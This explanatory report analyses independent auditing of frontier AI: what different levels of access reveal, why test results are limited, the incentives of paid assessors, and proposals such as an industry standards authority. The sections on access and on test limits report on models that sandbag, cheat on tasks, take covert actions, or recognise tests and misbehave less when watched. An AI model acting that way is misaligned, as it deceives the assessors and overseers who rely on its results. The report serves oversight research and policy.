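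Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Desai also wants their reports to state what they left out, so that customers do not mistake a narrow finding for general approval. Desai's own firm would be well placed to meet these requirements, but all of them have long been normal in other kinds of audit.

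Under the accord, assessors report their findings to the board, so the public may learn only what the company or its agreement with the assessor allows. The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms similarly. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards, and the accord allows that laws might eventually follow.

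### What different kinds of access reveal

An assessor's access limits what it can conclude. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued this early on in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an assessor can only send a model inputs and read the outputs. White-box access covers the model's internal workings, including its parameters, and lets the assessor retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and used the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cited the paper when it told California's AI working group that rigorous independent evaluation needs information about training and deployment.

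If a model does badly when an assessor asks it to plan a cyberattack, it may lack the ability or it may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. The table shows how more access helps assessors tell the difference.

| What the assessor has | What it can do | What it can conclude from the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Try many prompts | The model did not show the ability in these tests |
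| The model's unedited reasoning | Look for signs that the model is holding back | The model did not appear to plan to fail |
| Model internals | Retrain the model on similar tasks and examine its internal activity | The ability is probably missing, if training does not bring it out |
| Records and staff | Read training logs and interview engineers | Nothing known about the training makes the result misleading |
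| A desk in the company | Watch training and decisions, and choose what to look at | The records match what the company does |

METR's test of GPT-5 in 2025 shows the value of the second and fourth rows. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, and this helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

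Later that year, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. Such an assessor still depends on the company's honesty, because the company selects the documents and the people. Embedded staff depend on it less, because they can follow decisions as they are made and ask an engineer about something that no manager thought to mention.

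*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, turns this idea into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. The levels run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A shared scale could fill part of the gap in the White House accord by letting readers see when two "independent audits" differ in rigour. METR's work at Anthropic went deeper than most earlier assessments, but it fell far short of AAL-4 because it lasted eleven weeks and relied on figures supplied by the company.

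Deep access increases the risk of theft, because each outsider who can reach a model or its training secrets is another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's own equipment reduces this risk because the secrets can stay in the building, but it also gives the developer control of the equipment that assessors use.

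The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, argues that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Internal teams do know more, but that is also the reason to give outsiders more access, because assessors who know less than the company's staff have little chance of noticing what the staff have missed.

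### The limits of test results

Even an assessor with full access must rely on tests whose meaning is often uncertain. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that many questions remain about the science and independence of outside evaluation.

A test may not measure the property it is named after. If a CV-screening vendor tests its software with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, the results can show some bias by sex and ethnicity, but not whether the software marks down older applicants because of their graduation dates. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. Many were presented as tests of something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without defining it clearly, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

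Surveys have the same weakness. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on asking its staff how much AI helped them, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR also had evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys.

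A test can also become too easy. By August 2026, the best task-based tests that Anthropic used for automated research had saturated, meaning its models scored close to the maximum. If one model solves 98% of the tasks and its successor solves 99%, the test cannot show whether the successor is slightly or vastly better.

When a model passes, the assessor knows only that its tests found no problem. Suppose the assessor tries 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.3%. The assessor can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than three such requests in a thousand. If users make a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will make,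 but an attacker will look for requests that nobody tested.

Companies can overlook gaps in their own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. As a result, it revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Another problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, and human judges about 92%. Recognising a test does not prove that a model acts on it, but later work that year found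 that some do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

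Assessors can reduce this problem by observing models doing real work, and this is one of the better arguments for embedding them in companies. Embedded assessors can check records of what a model did while writing the company's software, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

The choice of what to test matters as much as the quality of the tests. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. To be useful, then, an assessment has to start from the harm and the people who would suffer it. The autumn agreements concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a rejected job applicant could not learn from any of them whether a model treats older people fairly.

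Results also become outdated when the model changes. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier version of the calculation behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. If models now improve twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, an assessment that would have stayed relevant for a year then becomes outdated in six months.

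## What happens when the company under review pays the assessor

Many assessors depend on fees from the companies they examine, unlike METR when it reviews Anthropic. A client that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year, so an assessor can gain from being lenient.

How much an assessor gains from a false pass depends on the risk of getting caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit firm makes £20,000 a year from the CV-screening vendor and expects to keep the work for five years. If it fails the vendor and loses the work, it gives up £100,000. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm £1 million in lost business, the expected penalty is only £20,000. Failing the vendor becomes more profitable only if the chance of exposure rises above 10%, or if the vendor can no longer drop the firm.

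ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from advising the clients they certify, but those clients still pay for the certification. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. Even an unpaid assessor feels some pressure to please the developer, because the developer decides whether to invite it back.

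### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original rules, the factory hired and paid the auditor.

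Those rules contained safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

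*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. The regulator let the four economists change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
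| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that the auditor expects | Unannounced visits to re-check 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor had. Near the end of the second year they also visited some plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

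Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

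Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. Since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because a few very dirty plants influence it heavily. It nearly halves when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

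The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, probably because an accurate audit put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the share was under 10%.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also caution that the effects could weaken over time, for instance if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

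Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. The state's revised rules cite the study, according to 3ie, which funded it.

### Ratings, implants and aircraft

Credit ratings show what can happen when clients choose among assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence on the effect of payment, from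 a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One was paid by the companies and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, so that they would earn something even if the bank hired another agency, but banks still chose which agencies to ask.

The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its assessor, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system and design files. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never examined the implants or PIP's business records, so PIP could prepare and show records of the approved silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires assessors of such devices,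 known as notified bodies, to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. An AI developer could similarly deceive an assessor by supplying a more cautious version of a model than the one its customers use. To catch this, the assessor would have to test the customers' version without warning.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegated oversight can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own employees check designs on its behalf, because it cannot inspect every part of an airliner itself. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and made it more powerful late in the design. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which the software repeatedly forced the nose down, killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little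 about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had checked it adequately. Delegation can work, but the agency needs enough experts of its own to recognize what it should not delegate, as does a state that relies on private AI auditors.

### Britain's plan for the assurance market

The British government wants to improve the firms that check AI, an activity it calls assurance. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), counts 524 companies in the British assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Firms that independently check other companies' systems are a fairly small part of that market. The ministry found that buyers could not easily judge the quality of these services, and that none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited body.

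DSIT considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, or having UKAS accredit firms. It chose to start with individuals because the standards needed for the other two were still immature, and it worried that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that did not exist. It also promised to work out what information assessors need from developers and to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round due to open in spring 2026.

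The main visible result so far is a consortium that the government launched in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* lists its tasks, which include developing a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a map of the information that assessors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* adds that the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute have central roles in the work on innovation and measurement.

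None of these measures changes who chooses or pays the assessor. Gujarat's auditors already had degrees and certificates, and many filed false reports anyway. Professional certification should help with assessors who are honest but not skilled enough. It would discourage leniency mainly if a professional body could expel members and had a way to discover false reports.

The work on access is more promising, because an assessor can report only what it sees. DSIT points to secure computing environments, piloted by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, that let an outsider run tests without either side exposing its secrets. But such tools only help if the developer agrees to use them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from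 the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS then approve the firms that meet them. Government departments would have a list of approved suppliers, which private customers could also use. Being listed would affect incentives more than a personal certificate, because a listed firm would have something valuable to lose. In the earlier calculation, if removal from the list cost the firm another £1 million, honesty would become more profitable at a 5% chance of exposure instead of 10%.

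### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US Congress create a federal body to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers don't choose their own. The memo argues that private auditors are needed partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That argument also counts against the plan, since a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could itself face political pressure.

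| Change in Gujarat | British roadmap | Clearinghouse proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | No | Yes |
| Auditors' fees come from a pool | No | Yes, from developers that opt in |
| Others re-check the auditor's results | No | Not one of its four main recommendations, though government oversight could include it |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No | Not one of its four main recommendations |

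The clearinghouse thus has two of the four changes tested in Gujarat. Without re-checks, those two might achieve much less. An assigned auditor doesn't need to please the client to be hired again, but it could still save money by doing little work, or accept a favour from the developer. Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that auditors whom nobody monitors would simply keep any extra pay.

Voluntary membership is another weakness, because developers that expect a bad report can stay out. Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, yet about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. The researchers found signs that, under the usual system, the missing plants included especially dirty ones. Reluctant developers would join a clearinghouse only if customers, insurers or the law required its audits.

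Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. A fee pool can address this more easily than individual contracts, for example by charging developers in proportion to revenue while paying every auditor the full cost of the work.

### Making assessors liable

Courts can also discourage false reports by letting people who relied on them sue the assessor. Financial auditors already face such claims. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, discusses the idea for AI in *Independent Evaluations*. It argues that audits will need agreed criteria for the work and for the people who do it. Courts would need these criteria too, since they cannot easily find an auditor careless without some account of what a careful one would have done. Elsewhere, NTIA suggests that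 a healthy practice of outside evaluation may depend partly on exposure to liability.

The PIP breast implant case shows how uncertain compensation claims against assessors can be. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies, which assess medical devices, had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The court left compensation largely to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim that year, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland, the notified body in the case, negligent in 2021.

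Liability works best against assessors that can pay. If an AI system causes $1 billion in damage and the firm that passed it has $5 million in assets and insurance, the other $995 million does not deter the firm. Heavy liability could also drive away non-profit assessors, or lead auditors to write such narrow conclusions that nobody could rely on them. A reasonable compromise would make assessors liable for false statements about what they did and found, but not for every danger they failed to foresee.

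### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so an auditor assigned at random had little reason to seek favor with any one plant. There are only a handful of frontier developers. If a clearinghouse assigned audits at random among five of them, an assessor that did one audit a year would have a 49% chance of being assigned the same developer again within three years. The assessor's staff might also hope to work for that developer one day. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from choosing a lenient firm, but assessors would have more reason to stay on good terms with developers than Gujarat's auditors had with plants.

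Frequent changes of assessor would also waste what each one learns about the developer. A pollution auditor can do a season's work in a day, whereas METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, a three-year term that the developer cannot end early might be sensible.

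Qualified people are also scarce. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* quotes a finding of a "substantial gap" between the demand for and supply of responsible AI experts, and British assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to find staff who know machine learning, law and governance. Gujarat was able to draw its re-checkers from engineering colleges that never competed for the same audits. But in frontier AI, the re-checker would often be a rival of the first assessor, or a government institute that needs the developer's consent to see the model.

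The re-check is the hardest part to copy for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and two people with the same instruments could measure the same chimney ten days apart. Two teams trying to break a model's safeguards may use different methods and honestly reach different results, and the developer may have changed the model between their tests.

Two assessors using identical methods can still get different results by chance. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of a certain kind of request, and each assessor tries 200 such requests. Their measured rates will differ by more than 4 percentage points about one time in fifteen. Paying assessors for accuracy based on a single comparison like this would partly reward luck. Gujarat's formula reduced the problem by averaging over nine pollutants and many visits. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker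 could also discourage assessors from looking for unusual faults, which is one of the main reasons to invite them.

Some AI audits are much more like a pollution reading, which a second assessor can check. If the CV-screening vendor had to keep a copy of each version it submitted for audit, a second assessor could run the same paired CVs through it and compare the scores. In Illinois, someone could check whether a test report that an auditor described existed and covered the right model. Neither method would work for an auditor's opinion that a new model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, because a second assessor would have no instrument for checking it.

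## Plans for an industry standards authority

Since July 2026, several heads of AI companies have backed plans for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to oversee frontier developers. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Stockbrokers cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

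### How FINRA works

A broker must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Under the statute in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), the registration takes effect only when the broker joins a registered association, or an exchange if the broker trades only there. Most brokers meet this requirement by joining FINRA.

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms and operating revenue of $1.66 billion. About 60% of this revenue came from regulatory fees, including charges based on a firm's income and its trading. FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. A firm that dislikes the result of an examination therefore can't respond by paying less.

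FINRA's staff draft a new rule and usually discuss it with committees of member firms before it goes to the board, where public members outnumber industry members. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which generally takes comments for 21 days and has up to 240 days to approve or reject it. In limited cases a rule takes effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days.

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms it chose according to risk, or about three for every ten members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns, and imposed $74.2 million in fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA does not budget for income from fines or tie staff pay to them, so it has little financial reason to punish firms unfairly.

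The most severe penalty for a firm is expulsion, which normally puts a broker out of business. FINRA expelled one firm in 2025, and its *Key Statistics* shows 19 expulsions in the five years before that. Since 2025, an expulsion has generally not taken effect until the SEC has reviewed it or the deadline to request a review has passed. FINRA said in a Federal Register notice (2025) that it made this change because of a lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a broker it wanted to expel for disobeying an order. In 2024, a federal appeals court had barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision.

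FINRA's critics include Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes him as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites a consultancy, SLCG, on FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, though SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it benefits from suspicion of brokers, but its count uses public records that others can check.

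An older and more serious failure involved FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its dealers, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement. The economists could discover the pattern because the quotes were public. If an AI authority kept its test results secret, outsiders would be much less likely to notice a similar failure.

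### From an essay to a stalled executive order

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. It proposes an American standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

The body would first choose benchmarks and thresholds. Any model that met the thresholds would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its parameters were public. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with government laboratories on tests involving national security. Developers would help design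 the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret.

Reviews would be voluntary until the body had shown that its tests worked. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Everyone else would be exempt, including the CV-screening vendor, even if its product used a frontier model.

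Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His rivals praised the idea but favoured different plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power to block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

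The Treasury was already working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Developers had complained that the government's recent interventions, such as the one against Fable 5, were unpredictable. The plan would have let AI companies help set safety standards, along with Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks. It was not clear what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

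Kahn explains the choice of the SEC by saying that no other federal agency has explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That is not quite right, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises one for the futures industry. The SEC's power over FINRA comes from a law about securities firms, so compulsory membership for AI developers would probably need a new law.

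The plan stalled over the summer. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

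### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies began their discussions before Amodei's public call on 12 September for developers to cooperate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later.

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李 lists four main tasks from that report:

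- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- set up a system for certifying outside auditors

The authority would also decide which models need assessment. The companies had not agreed on whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some planners thought had too few resources. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a launch.

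Certifying auditors could be the most useful of the four tasks, because nobody yet accredits auditors of frontier AI. But if the developers control the authority, they will decide who is qualified to audit them. The planners have also considered Beth Barnes as a scientific adviser. She founded and heads METR, which would be an obvious candidate for certification, so she would have to give up one of the roles or at least take no part in decisions about METR. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive.

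Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with them, but the worry is reasonable. If a review cost $5 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion a year and 5% for one with $100 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most small companies, as long as the large ones did not control the threshold.

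### Competing regulators and a stock exchange

Another design would have several private regulators instead of one. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest and best way to achieve them. A regulator whose clients fell short of those outcomes would lose its licence.

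Similarly, the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2026 measure is more modest and includes working groups on standards.

Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also reward lenient regulators, as it did among credit-rating agencies. The state would have to detect leniency from the results, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict and a lax regulator each oversee five developers. Each year, a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster under the strict regulator and a 2% chance under the lax one. In 86% of years, neither group would have a disaster, so the state would have nothing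 to compare. The design would work better for CV screening, where the state could measure errors across thousands of applicants.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange founded to encourage companies to plan further ahead, has proposed listing rules on AI. The rules would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Like FINRA, exchanges are self-regulatory organisations whose rules the SEC reviews.

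Listing rules would be well timed to reach the most important developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public in July. However, the rules would bind only companies that list on the exchange that adopts them, and larger exchanges would readily accept the others. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress dealt with this problem by having the SEC make every exchange require independent audit committees. A similar order for AI examinations would stop companies from avoiding them by choosing a different exchange.

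### Expertise, speed and independence

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, gives reasons for relying on private experts in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He argues that governments know less about AI than developers do and that their procedures are too slow to keep up with changes in the technology. He adds that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run entirely by the American government.

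The argument about expertise is good, but the authority's speed depends more on its design. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. If each update went through FINRA's full procedure, the SEC could take 240 days to approve it, and two more updates would be due before the first took effect. An AI authority would need permission to change its tests immediately, with the supervisor free to object later. The supervisor would then need enough experts to recognise a bad test, which brings back the shortage of experts that the plan was meant to avoid.

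Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raised five unresolved questions in a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations. A federally supervised body still looked likely then, but all five questions also apply to the companies' own plan.

- **Independence:** Industry money creates a conflict of interest. A majority of public members on the board helps, though their interests can shift over time.
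- **National security:** The body would hold unreleased models and dangerous findings from every leading developer, so foreign spies would want to get into it. If the security agencies took control in response, the public might learn very little.
- **Legitimacy:** Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
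- **Access and talent:** Developers now decide what outsiders see, one release at a time, and they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.
- **Measurement:** Tests become too easy, reports leave out the uncertainty in results, and systems change after a test.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate specifications, testing equipment and evaluation. Money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This addresses a weakness in the companies' plan, in which the developers would fund the body that writes the standards. The obvious sources of outside money are Congress, which has been slow to act on AI, and charitable foundations, some of which have ties to the industry.

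### Limits on delegation, and the accounting model

Frazier thinks the case for private experts is incomplete because self-regulation has often failed and the US Constitution limits what governments can delegate. The Supreme Court set one such limit in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours that bound their competitors. Four years later it upheld a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices for a government commission to approve. The appeals court drew on the same principle in the Alpine case.

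A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write binding rules for Meta would be much like the first coal law, but closer to the second if a federal agency had to approve the rules and review serious penalties. The Standards Authority would avoid this problem because it would have no government power, which also means it could not compel anyone.

One difficulty with federal supervision is that an AI body under the SEC would answer indirectly to the White House. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. President Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

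Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes an independent board that would write standards for frontier developers, with auditors to check that each developer followed them. The proposal follows the example of accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards, which the profession itself ran for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the profession replaced it with a board whose members work full-time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no say in the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

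This plan would protect the standards from both the developers and the president better than the others would. But the accountants' club took 28 years to become an independent board, and it changed because a regulator had something the club wanted. The three AI companies face no such pressure from the White House, which asked them to write their own standards. Accounting standards also have force because governments require them, and US law makes listed companies pay for the board that writes the American ones.

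### What happens to a developer that refuses

| Plan | Consequence of refusing | What could make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | None, apart from bad publicity | A fixed date for compulsory review |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The developer cannot deploy the model in the United States | A law that gives the body this power |
| Treasury proposal | Undecided when the plan stalled | A law that makes membership compulsory |
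| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not set out; the authority would have no legal power | Contracts or laws that require membership |
| Licensed private regulators | In Hadfield and Clark's version, the developer breaks the law; under California's 2025 bill, it would have gone without a legal defence | A requirement to use a regulator |
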